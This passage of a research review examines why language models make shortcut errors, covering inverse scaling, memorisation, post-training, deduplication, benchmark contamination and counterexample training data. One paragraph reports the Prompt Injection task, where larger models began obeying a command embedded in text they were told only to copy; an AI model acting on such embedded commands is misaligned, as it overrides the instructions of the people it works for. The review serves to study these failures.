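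Larger models answered more questions correctly. But among models without post-training, the share of wrong answers also rose considerably with size, because avoidant answers became rarer. Much of what Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it is weak evidence that small models could detect which questions were beyond them. Still, it is easier for a user to see that such text is useless than to notice that a plausible answer is wrong.

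The study also found that GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and that no LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest group of questions in any subject. These results include wrong answers of all kinds, and the researchers did not test whether a misleading cue caused them. Some of the subjects are also hard for people, who expected to get many of even the city questions wrong.

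All of these models are now old, and none of the three studies from 2023 and 2024 covered reasoning models like those used in 2026.

### Do long answers cause large models to fail?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports inverse scaling on ordinary test questions and attributes it to wordiness. Hakim tested 31 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard tests of arithmetic, reading, science and common sense. Models with at least 70 billion parameters did better on 715 problems, while those with 10 billion or fewer did better on 115, or 7.7%.

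Hakim proposes that large models make mistakes because they write too much. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three different prompts.

| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Keep the answer brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Give only the answer | 69.5% | 61.7% |

Asking for brief answers cut the gap from 44 percentage points to 15. On the problems from two of the tests, GSM8K (arithmetic) and MMLU-STEM (science), the large models moved ahead. Hakim concludes that they already had the ability and that ordinary prompts concealed it.

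The experiment shows that the prompt matters, but it is weak evidence that length was the cause, partly because of how Hakim chose the problems. He picked all 115 because large models had done badly on them and small models had done well, so almost any change of prompt should help the large models more. Alexander's re-test had the same weakness. Testing the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems would avoid it.

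Chance could also have put many problems on the list. Hakim reports 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but the list of the 31 models has only four, all versions of Meta's Llama. If four models each have an independent 80% chance of solving a problem, at least one will fail it 59% of the time, and the group's average will then be 75% or lower. A problem counted as inverse scaling if the small models led by as little as five points.

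The brief prompts also changed the requested answer format. For multiple-choice questions, the ordinary prompt contained the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation. A program then searched each response for a letter and marked the response wrong if there was none. A large model that explained the right answer without naming its letter would have been marked wrong under the ordinary prompt, but would have passed when the brief prompt asked for the letter. In arithmetic, the program looked for a number after an equals sign or a phrase such as "the answer is", so long working gives it more chances to pick up the wrong number.

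On the reading test, where even the ordinary prompt told models to answer only "Yes" or "No", the gap did not shrink (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). Hakim attributes this to reading questions needing more elaboration. The gap would also persist if much of the benefit on other tests came from telling models how to present their answers. Hakim's hand check of 200 randomly chosen responses is evidence against this second explanation, since the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But a random sample can miss a problem concentrated in the 115 questions where large models scored badly. Asking for a letter while allowing any length of explanation would separate the effect of answer format from the effect of length.

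The reversals rest on only 13 arithmetic problems and 11 science problems. The large models' 7.7-point lead in arithmetic is equivalent to one problem. Hakim also describes the overall reduction in the gap as an upper bound, because the four large models in the experiment were unusually prone to overthinking.

Hakim argues that memorised answers did not cause the errors, because responses varied in wording and length. But a model can reword a memorised answer, so this variation does not rule out recall. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a more direct test, which replaces the facts in a question with fictitious ones and checks whether a model's wrong answer is the correct answer to the original question. This was true of 1.0% to 3.2% of failures on reasoning questions, so plain copying was rare on that test, although models did worse when the facts were unfamiliar. Hakim's 115 problems have no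 altered versions, so there is no way to tell how much recall contributed to the errors on them.

On questions not designed to trip up large models, large models did better about six times as often as small ones. Inverse scaling also appears to be uncommon in models that process images, where *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports it in 375 of 10,434 comparisons within model families.

### Which cues still mislead larger models?

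Several 2026 studies have compared sizes within current model families. The clearest decline is in copying a wrong answer already in the prompt. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models arithmetic word problems with worked reasoning, followed by a wrong final answer that contradicted it. Models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, from five families, copied the wrong answer between 47% and 100% of the time. The rate began to fall at 14 billion parameters and was close to zero at 32 billion. The large models no longer relied on the final answer, but they solved far more problems with the reasoning than without it, which shows they were still using it.

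Larger models also depend less on how common a word is. When a model can get little information from the text it is given, it may fall back on words that are common in general. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures this tendency in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models without post-training. The tendency falls roughly with the square of the width of the model's internal representation, so doubling the width cuts it to about a quarter. Artificially weakening the tendency improved the models' reasoning, which suggests that it causes some errors, though it is not itself an error.

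Arithmetic gives a similar result. According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), the smaller Qwen2.5 models do clearly better on calculations that appear in a collection of training text than on those that don't, as one would expect if they had memorised them. This gap shrinks as the models get larger, and the remaining errors are increasingly in calculations that involve carrying. Those errors are mistakes in applying a method, which fits Gwern's argument that a large enough model, given enough varied examples, will learn the general rule.

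But larger models are not less easily misled by every cue. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) examines models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters that consult stored notes, some of them outdated. Making an outdated note look recent misled the larger models more. The note's position misled them less, and a sign that it came from an authority had about the same effect at every size. Recent information is usually more reliable, so a model that has learned this well will be easier to mislead when it isn't. Labeling the current information stopped the 8-billion-parameter model from relying on the old notes at all, but did little for the smaller ones. Since 8 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, these trends may not continue in the largest models.

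Many errors that have nothing to do with shortcuts also persist. *ARBOR* (2026) sorts the failures in long written reasoning into types, such as abandoning a line of thought or settling on an answer too early, and compares Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same questions. Only one type became rarer at both increases in size, so a larger model's remaining mistakes on easy questions need not be shortcut errors. Because the rates are per 100 steps of reasoning, the larger models may still have got fewer questions wrong.

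Researchers also need to check that a model can do the task without a misleading cue. In *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026), one model family seemed to get worse at reading diagrams with reversed arrows as size increased, but some of its models could not read the arrows in ordinary diagrams either.

### How much of the change is due to size?

The best evidence on size alone comes from model families that had no post-training and whose developer trained every model on the same amount of text. The original GPT-3 models each saw 300 billion word-pieces, and Anthropic's fully trained contest models each saw 400 billion. Memo Trap accuracy fell with size in both families, so for models of that period, size by itself could make the recitation problem worse. The PaLM results from 8 billion parameters upwards are just as well controlled, and there larger models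 did better on most of the prize tasks, but not all.

The drop in tempting answers between GPT-3 and ChatGPT is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because post-training changed and size probably did not. It does show that developers can remove most errors of a given kind without building a larger model.

Post-training can reduce shortcut errors, but it does not always help. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model measures its effect directly. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, the base version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the wrong answer in the prompt 90% of the time, and the post-trained version did so 59% of the time. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, 12 of 13 post-trained models relied significantly less on word frequency than their base versions. But when McKenzie and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes, inverse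 scaling was stronger in the models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained to follow instructions, which were more likely to correct the text anyway.

Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA. Both models in a pair had the same pre-training, but only one was post-trained. The post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. This design varies size and post-training separately, which most comparisons of commercial models cannot do, but Zhou and colleagues used it to study errors in general rather than shortcut errors. Testing several sizes of a current model family on matched pairs of questions, with and without post-training, would show how much size and post-training each contribute to shortcut errors.

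## Why would size strengthen or weaken a shortcut?

A larger model usually knows a familiar answer better, but it is usually also better at following an instruction that rules that answer out. When the familiar answer is wrong, the first improvement lowers accuracy and the second raises it, so whether accuracy rises or falls with size depends on which grows faster.

### Why training produces shortcuts

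Pre-training lowers a model's average prediction error over all its text, so a cue that usually works is worth learning even if it sometimes fails. Suppose "Absence makes the heart grow" appears 100 times in the training text. "Fonder" follows 99 times, and "heavy" follows once, in a passage that asks for an unusual ending. The standard measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. A model that gives each word a 50% chance has an average error of 0.693. If it gives "fonder" 99% instead, the error drops to 0.056. Learning to use the request to predict the exception can remove only the remaining 0.056, so learning the phrase reduces the error about eleven times as much as learning when not to use it.

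The example understates the value of reading requests, because the same skill helps with many other passages, but it shows why a model can learn a phrase long before it learns to ignore it. Similarly, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that in a simpler kind of model, relying on a misleading cue can improve performance on data that resemble the training data. Models also learn simple regularities early; for example, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes GPT-2 models whose predictions first matched the frequencies of single words and later those of longer word sequences.

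### The distractor-task account

McKenzie et al. and Wei et al. suggest that accuracy on a task with a tempting shortcut passes through three stages as models grow. On the beagle question, the smallest models guess, medium-sized ones take the shortcut of ignoring the "not", and large ones take the "not" into account, so accuracy falls and then recovers. Wei et al. call this explanation speculative.

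In the beagle example, the distractor task is a step in the real task, because a model must classify a beagle as a dog before it can identify "dog" as the wrong answer. In other cases, the distractor only resembles the real task. For example, rounding to decimal places is similar to rounding to significant figures but is not a step in it.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the shortcut and the instruction compete. The shortcut's pull is the log-odds it adds for the wrong answer, and the instruction's pull is the log-odds it adds for the right one. If *d* is the instruction's pull minus the shortcut's, the language model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

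| Model | Pull of the shortcut | Pull of the instruction | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| Large | 5 | 8 | +3 | 95% |

The instruction's pull grows with each increase in size, but accuracy still falls from the small model to the medium one because the shortcut's pull grows by 3 and the instruction's by only 1.5. The shortcut's pull is strongest in the large model, but the instruction's pull there is stronger still. If the instruction's pull in the large model had reached only 4, accuracy would be 27%, which is better than the medium model's but worse than the small one's. PaLM's scores on Memo Trap followed that pattern.

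These percentages assume that the model picks an answer at random according to its probabilities. The Inverse Scaling Prize counted whichever answer was more probable, so if every question had these same pulls, the three models would score 0%, 0% and 100%. Real questions have different pulls, so the score changes gradually as the net pull crosses zero on more of them.

### Memorisation grows with size

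Larger models memorise more, at least where researchers can compare a model's output with its training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They gave each model the opening of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 word-pieces exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points.

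A larger model might also complete a passage it had never seen because it predicts text better. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did not do noticeably better than smaller ones.

Models also reproduced a passage more often when the training text contained more copies of it and when they were given a longer opening. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after an opening of 50 word-pieces and 65% after 450. Both results are consistent with models reciting the original when given an altered version of a famous puzzle, since the altered version keeps most of a much-copied text.

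The 19-point figure comes from a sample chosen to include a lot of repeated text. When given long openings from randomly chosen passages, the largest model completed 7% of them and the smallest 4%. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) tested much smaller models and also found that those with more layers typically memorised more.

The training text can matter more than size. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had used only part of the Pile, added other sources and removed repeated text, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which of these made the difference. In their test, the memorised continuation is always the right one. The results therefore support the claim that size strengthens the shortcut, but they don't show how often a model would recite a passage after being told not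 to.

### When extra capacity hurts rare cases

A large model can also keep using a shortcut because it has room to memorise the exceptions one by one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so gender was a useful shortcut. The smallest network got 25.6% wrong in the group it did worst on. The largest networks got more than 60% wrong in their worst group, blond men, even though their average accuracy was higher.

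The large networks classified every training photograph correctly, including the blond men. Sagawa and colleagues argue that the networks memorised those men individually and used gender for everyone else, which fails on blond men they have not seen. They think training favours whichever solution leaves the fewest examples to memorise. Suppose the shortcut works for 2,700 of 3,000 examples, leaving 300 to memorise, while the real feature is hard to read and leaves 600. The network would then use the shortcut. If the shortcut worked for only half the examples, it would leave 1,500, and the real feature would leave fewer to memorise. In the researchers' simulations, extra size stopped hurting when the shortcut failed as often as it worked.

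The result appears only when the shortcut holds for a large majority of examples and is easier to read than the real feature, and when the large network fits its training data perfectly. It also depends on the extra weight the researchers gave the rare groups in training. Without that weighting, small and large networks both did badly on those groups.

Language models seldom meet the condition of fitting their pre-training data perfectly, because there is too much text, and it is too unpredictable, to memorise in full. A perfect fit is more plausible when a developer trains a large model further on a small set of questions. The experiment therefore shows one way size can hurt, but it is not evidence that this happens in chatbots.

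It is also compatible with Gwern's argument that varied data push large models towards general rules, since both depend on how much a model can memorise relative to the number of exceptions in its training data. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) turns this into a prediction that once a shortcut fails in enough different settings, storing the exceptions takes more capacity than learning the real rule. It proposes testing this on artificial data in which the shortcut reverses from one setting to the next.

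### Probable answers are easier to give

Models can take shortcuts without having memorised a particular passage. They also do better when the right answer is ordinary-looking text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet. It got 51% right when the message was a normal sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. One message should have decoded to "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 changed "Annathon" to the more common name "Annabeth".

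The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second how common the answer is in general. For two competing answers, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two log-odds, the same form as the toy model. If a model assigned all its probability to one rule for the cipher, only one answer would fit, and how common that answer was would not matter. When several rules remain plausible, several answers can fit, and the most common of them has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim that systems trained to predict text should behave much as if they did this calculation, not that they actually carry it out.

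The effect persisted in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1's accuracy on the same cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model also wrote more reasoning when the answer was improbable. o1 scored much higher than GPT-4, but its gap between probable and improbable answers is not clearly smaller. In log-odds of success, the gap is about 1.9 for GPT-4 and 2.6 for o1, although the two studies may not have grouped the messages identically. In the toy model's terms, o1 seems better at the task but about as biased towards ordinary text.

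A later observation is consistent with this. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded a message in a similar cipher, but its written reasoning repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because the result "does not make sense in English". This observation does not measure the effect of probability.

### Measuring both pulls

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced a fall and recovery in accuracy inside models as they trained. The test sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The shortcut is to repeat "John", the name that appears twice. Early in training, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 32% of the time, even though it was steadily getting better at predicting text in general. It later became highly accurate.

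The researchers looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Some heads were already copying the repeated name at the low point. Replacing their output with an average raised the log-odds of the right name by 0.80. Another head, which suppresses the repeated name in the finished model, was almost inactive. When they replaced this head's parameters in the early model with those from the finished model, the log-odds rose from −0.75 to +0.85 and accuracy rose to 69%.

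This is good evidence that accuracy can fall and recover because a shortcut develops before the mechanism that overrides it. But the experiment follows models through training and does not compare models of different sizes, and it does not explain why copying develops first.

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes. They put a short text before questions such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much the text raised the model's raw scores for a misleading word and for the right answer. The difference between two words' raw scores is their log-odds. The table compares Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million and 13 billion parameters.

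| Text before the question | Change for the misleading word | Change for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A related fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | 7.06 → 3.90 | 1.35 → 3.34 |
| A random word, such as "Calculator." | 0.82 → 1.97 | 0.10 → −0.21 |

The larger model was misled less by related facts but more by random words. The Pythia family showed the same pattern. These figures measure the change caused by the added text, so a model can still answer "Berlin" if it favoured that answer strongly enough beforehand. The results also differ from the toy model, in which the shortcut's influence always grows.

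Larger models were also better at resisting a false statement that the capital was Munich. The statement's effect on the misleading word fell from 9.69 to 2.30. This resistance is useful when the statement is a mistake, but if a user asks the model to suppose that Munich is the capital, the same reliance on stored knowledge would produce a shortcut error.

### What the account can predict

Experiments can test the distractor-task account. If it is right, medium-sized models should give mostly the shortcut answer when they are wrong, as Hagendorff and colleagues found with tempting questions. Weakening the shortcut inside a model should raise accuracy, as Dahiya and Blondin found. A model in the middle stage should also do well on the distractor task alone, though Wei and colleagues warn that this check is imperfect because the two tasks can help as well as hinder each other.

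Often, though, the account only redescribes the curve. Accuracy depends on the difference between the pulls, so the medium model's 12% could come from pulls of 4 and 2 or of 10 and 8. If accuracy is still falling in the largest model, a supporter can say that it is not large enough to reach the third stage. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the pulls separately, for example by comparing the probabilities of "fonder" and "heavy" before and after adding the instruction.

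Sorting tasks by cause has not reliably identified which ones recover. McKenzie and colleagues thought that distractor tasks fitted a U-shaped curve and that tasks with a strong prior were harder to predict. In PaLM, two of the four tasks in each group recovered. Into the Unknown did not recover in PaLM, but GPT-4 did well on it.

Some tasks do not follow the proposed order. In Prompt Injection, models first learned to copy a sentence, as instructed, but larger ones then began obeying the command inside it. McKenzie and colleagues expected this kind of error to keep growing with size. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports a similar trend in Qwen3 models asked to ignore distracting instructions. Without written reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion. In these tasks, getting better at following instructions strengthens the shortcut, so there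 is no clear reason to expect size alone to reverse the trend.

Even accurate measurements of both pulls in small models would not be enough to predict the size at which an error disappears. In the toy model, extending both trends in a straight line from the small and medium models would predict a pull of 7 for the shortcut and 3.5 for the instruction in the large model, giving an accuracy of 3% instead of 95%. The size at which the pulls become equal is also sensitive to small changes. If the large model is ten times the size of the medium one and both pulls change steadily with the logarithm of size, they become equal at about 2.5 times the medium model's size. If the instruction's pull reached only 5.5 in the large model instead of 8, they would become equal at about 6.3 times the medium model's size.

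Developers rarely train several large models of the same size, so a dip or recovery at one size in a model family could partly be due to chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a U-shaped curve in small models trained to count, and traced it to changes in the probability that a training run succeeds.

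## Does better training data reduce shortcut errors?

Better training data can reduce shortcut errors. The best evidence is for adding examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, although these often fix one kind of error but not similar ones. Developers can also delete repeated text, choose more accurate and instructive text, or keep test questions out of training. Those changes have other benefits, but researchers have rarely measured their effect on shortcut errors.

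### Removing repeated text

Text collected from the web contains many repeated passages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and two on cleaned versions. They removed documents that closely resembled others from one version, and repeated stretches of 50 or more word-pieces from the other.

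The researchers then let each model generate text without a prompt and looked for passages of 50 word-pieces that also occurred in its training text. After the models had gone through their training text once, such passages made up 1.9% of the output of the model trained on the original C4 and less than 0.2% of the output of the other two. Removing the repeats did not make the models worse at predicting new text. Some copying remained, especially of passages that had duplicates in the original C4. Carlini and colleagues, who tested the same three models, suggest that any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates.

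Neither team tested reasoning, and Lee and colleagues state that they did not focus on how duplicates affect benchmark tasks. Removing copies of a famous puzzle might make a model less likely to recite the solution, but people often retell such puzzles online in their own words, and a search for identical text would miss those versions.

Deduplication could delete useful counterexamples. Suppose one web page consists of a 100-word riddle, and another consists of the same riddle with one word changed, which changes the answer. Lee and colleagues' filter for similar documents compares runs of five words, and these two pages share 91 of their 101 distinct runs. Under the published formula, the filter would almost certainly flag them as duplicates, and it might keep only the standard version.

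Deduplication was already common before many of the failures described earlier. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the developers of nearly every larger model known at the time either removed duplicates or did not describe their data in enough detail to show whether they had. If later developers also removed duplicates, doing so has not been enough to stop models from reciting the river-crossing solution.

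### Instructive text

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to use better training data instead of more of it. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1 to write computer code, using 6 billion word-pieces of web text selected for "textbook quality" and 1 billion word-pieces of textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5. To select the web text, they used GPT-4 to help train a program that recognises instructive code. The table compares phi-1 with earlier models on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks (figures from *Dr. Boot*, 2025).

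| Model | Parameters | Training word-pieces | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | 577 billion | 29.3% |
| PaLM-Coder | 540 billion | 780 billion | 35.9% |

Phi-1's lead is clearly not due to its size, but instructive text may explain only part of it. The final stage of phi-1's training used coding exercises, which resemble the test more than ordinary web pages do.

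*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) compares versions of the next model, phi-1.5, that all have 1.3 billion parameters but were trained on filtered web text, synthetic text, or both. On GSM8K, a standard test of school maths problems, the web-only version got less than 3% right, while the synthetic-only version got 40.2% by writing code to find the answers. On HumanEval, the web-only version scored 17.2% and the synthetic-only version scored 34.1%.

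These are large differences for models of the same size. But a model can do better on ordinary maths and coding problems and still give the usual answer when a changed fact makes that answer wrong. The phi results show that instructive text can improve ability, but not whether it makes shortcuts less likely.

### A new version of a school maths test

High scores on GSM8K may partly reflect contamination, because its problems have been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, written by people who were not allowed to use language models. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed.

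The comparison is valid only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the tests on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers. When they showed people four old problems and one new one, people identified the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test may be slightly easier.

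The table gives results for some of the models. A positive drop means the model did worse on the new problems. The last column gives results from a repeat of the test with a prompt whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4% | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
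| Phi-3 mini (4k version) | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k version) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 | −3.4 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |

With the standard prompt, all the phi models and most Mistral models did worse on the new problems. Llama 3 8B's score dropped about as much as phi-1.5's, so the problem was not specific to textbook-style training. The strongest commercial models showed little or no drop. Most of the drops shrank with the other prompt, though. Each test also had only about 1,200 problems, so chance alone can easily produce a difference of two or three points.

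Even taken at face value, the drops are small compared with the phi models' scores. phi-2 solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. Most of phi-2's ability on the old test therefore carried over to problems it could not have memorised.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the drops were associated with signs of memorisation. For each model, they calculated the average probability it gave to the text of the GSM8K test problems, since models usually give a higher probability to text they have seen. Models that gave the problems a higher probability tended to show larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, which leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation, which would be a stronger link.

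Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points, but the model assigned the old problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training text, but their scores showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also inflate a score indirectly, by collecting training data that resemble the test or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

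### What leaked questions teach

Experiments that plant test questions in the training text give more direct evidence about contamination. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted. In the models trained on 100 billion word-pieces, inserting a question just once raised accuracy on it in three of the tests.

The models trained on planted questions did not reliably improve on other questions from the same test, and on the WinoGrande test they got worse at unseen questions. Seeing a reworded version of a question from MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not help a model answer the original. The developers suspect that a few leaked questions are not enough to teach the task.

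*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) looks for a similar benefit in recent models by deleting or shuffling words in test questions. It reports no evidence that models handled these changes better when their pre-training data included the source text.

Keeping test questions out of the training text therefore mainly makes scores more accurate. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes a way to correct scores when developers cannot keep the questions out. They deliberately add some test questions to the training text, measure how much this improves the model's results on those questions, and use that measurement to correct its score.

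### Covering the cases where a shortcut fails

A model can do badly on a case because its training text contains few like it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, asked models to multiply small numbers and counted how often each number occurred in the Pile, the models' training text. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth. For addition, GPT-J got 88% right and the gap was only 17 points.

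The gap disappeared when the rule was very easy. To convert decades into years, a model only has to add a zero to the end of the number. With eight worked examples, GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right and did equally well on common and rare numbers.

Smaller models had smaller gaps, but only because they got few multiplications right even with common numbers. There is no gap when a model fails every problem or has mastered the rule. This may explain why the gap grew with size here but shrank with size in the newer Qwen2.5 models discussed earlier.

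Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the difference. Some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. For example, round numbers such as 10 and 20 are common but also easy to multiply. A wrong answer for a rare number also may not be a shortcut error, since a model can make a mistake without following a misleading cue.

Training on counterexamples tests the role of coverage more directly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen eliminated most errors on their HANS test by adding sentence pairs in which word overlap gives the wrong answer. To check whether the models had only learned those sentence patterns, they left some patterns out of the added data and tested the models on them. BERT did well on pairs whose first sentence began with an adverb, whether or not that sentence implied the second, but on some other patterns the models relied on word overlap again.

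Later work found similar limits. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) notes that adding one kind of example often improves accuracy only on that kind. It cites an experiment in which training on HANS-style examples helped with a different word-overlap test, but only on sentences about as long as those in HANS.

People also have to know about a shortcut before they can write counterexamples to it. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) therefore proposes adding general data from other tasks instead. Counterexamples can also introduce misleading cues of their own, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). If every simplified river puzzle in the training data mentions a large boat, a model could learn to answer "one crossing" whenever the boat is large, even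 when the passengers don't all fit.

### When the training data reward a shortcut

Experiments with recent models confirm that the choice of examples can create a shortcut. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied questions about what people in a story believe, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks the beans are. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might give the right answers without reasoning about beliefs, and measured how well each rule worked. Four of the eight datasets they checked had such a shortcut. In one of them, Hi-ToM, a rule based on where the object was when a particular person left the scene gave the right answer 95% of the time.

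They then trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, another dataset with a shortcut. The smaller model's accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 49.5% to at least 93%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to below 33%. The larger model's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. These changes occurred whether the researchers trained the models on correct answers or rewarded correct answers.

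Hi-ToM also has a shortcut, so a model that had learned a different one by training on ExploreToM would do badly on it. The drop in Hi-ToM scores is therefore not clear evidence that the models reasoned less. But Zhong and colleagues also found that the trained models' written reasoning was worse than before.

Results from Zhong and colleagues also suggest that poor data can hide the benefit of a larger model. On OpenToM, a dataset in which they found no shortcut, models trained on correct answers scored 77.4% at 3 billion parameters and 83.1% at 7 billion. On ExploreToM, both sizes scored about 96%. They think a model does not have to be large to use a simple shortcut, though scores that high also leave little room for a larger model to do better.

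*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this in a more controlled setting, using models that perform a series of operations and write down each intermediate result. Different series sometimes give the same final result. For example, reversing a list and then sorting it gives the same result as only sorting it. When the training set contained such equivalences, models often reached the right final answer with wrong intermediate steps. When the researchers removed the equivalences, this gap between final answers and steps disappeared.

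### Memorising and reasoning can grow together

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a model that memorises more does not necessarily reason less, so good training data has to do more than prevent memorisation. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, if Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights, Ben must be lying, because otherwise Ann would be a knight who had lied. So Ben is a knave, and Ann, who told the truth about him, is a knight.

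Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people. They then altered each puzzle slightly, for example by changing one statement so that the answer changed. Their memorisation score is

(puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) / all puzzles.

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the puzzles are changed, scores 0.5. The trained models scored about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles from their training set, so they had memorised many of the answers.

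The models had also learned something general, since training on puzzles with one number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. As Llama's training went on, its memorisation score rose, but the share of its solved puzzles that it failed after a change fell. Both can happen because the score is a share of all the puzzles, including those the model never solved. If a model first solves 20 of 100 puzzles and fails 15 of those 20 after a change, its score is 0.15 and its failure share is 75%. If it later solves 90 and fails 50 of them, its score rises to 0.50 but its failure share falls to 56%.

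Training on more examples helped further. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. By contrast, the Hubble models learned little beyond the few leaked questions in their training data.

But the trained models' accuracy fell to nearly zero when Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. Knights told the truth in every training puzzle, as they also tend to in stories, so the models could solve those puzzles without reading the definitions. The models had learned much of the logic but still made a shortcut error on the definitions.

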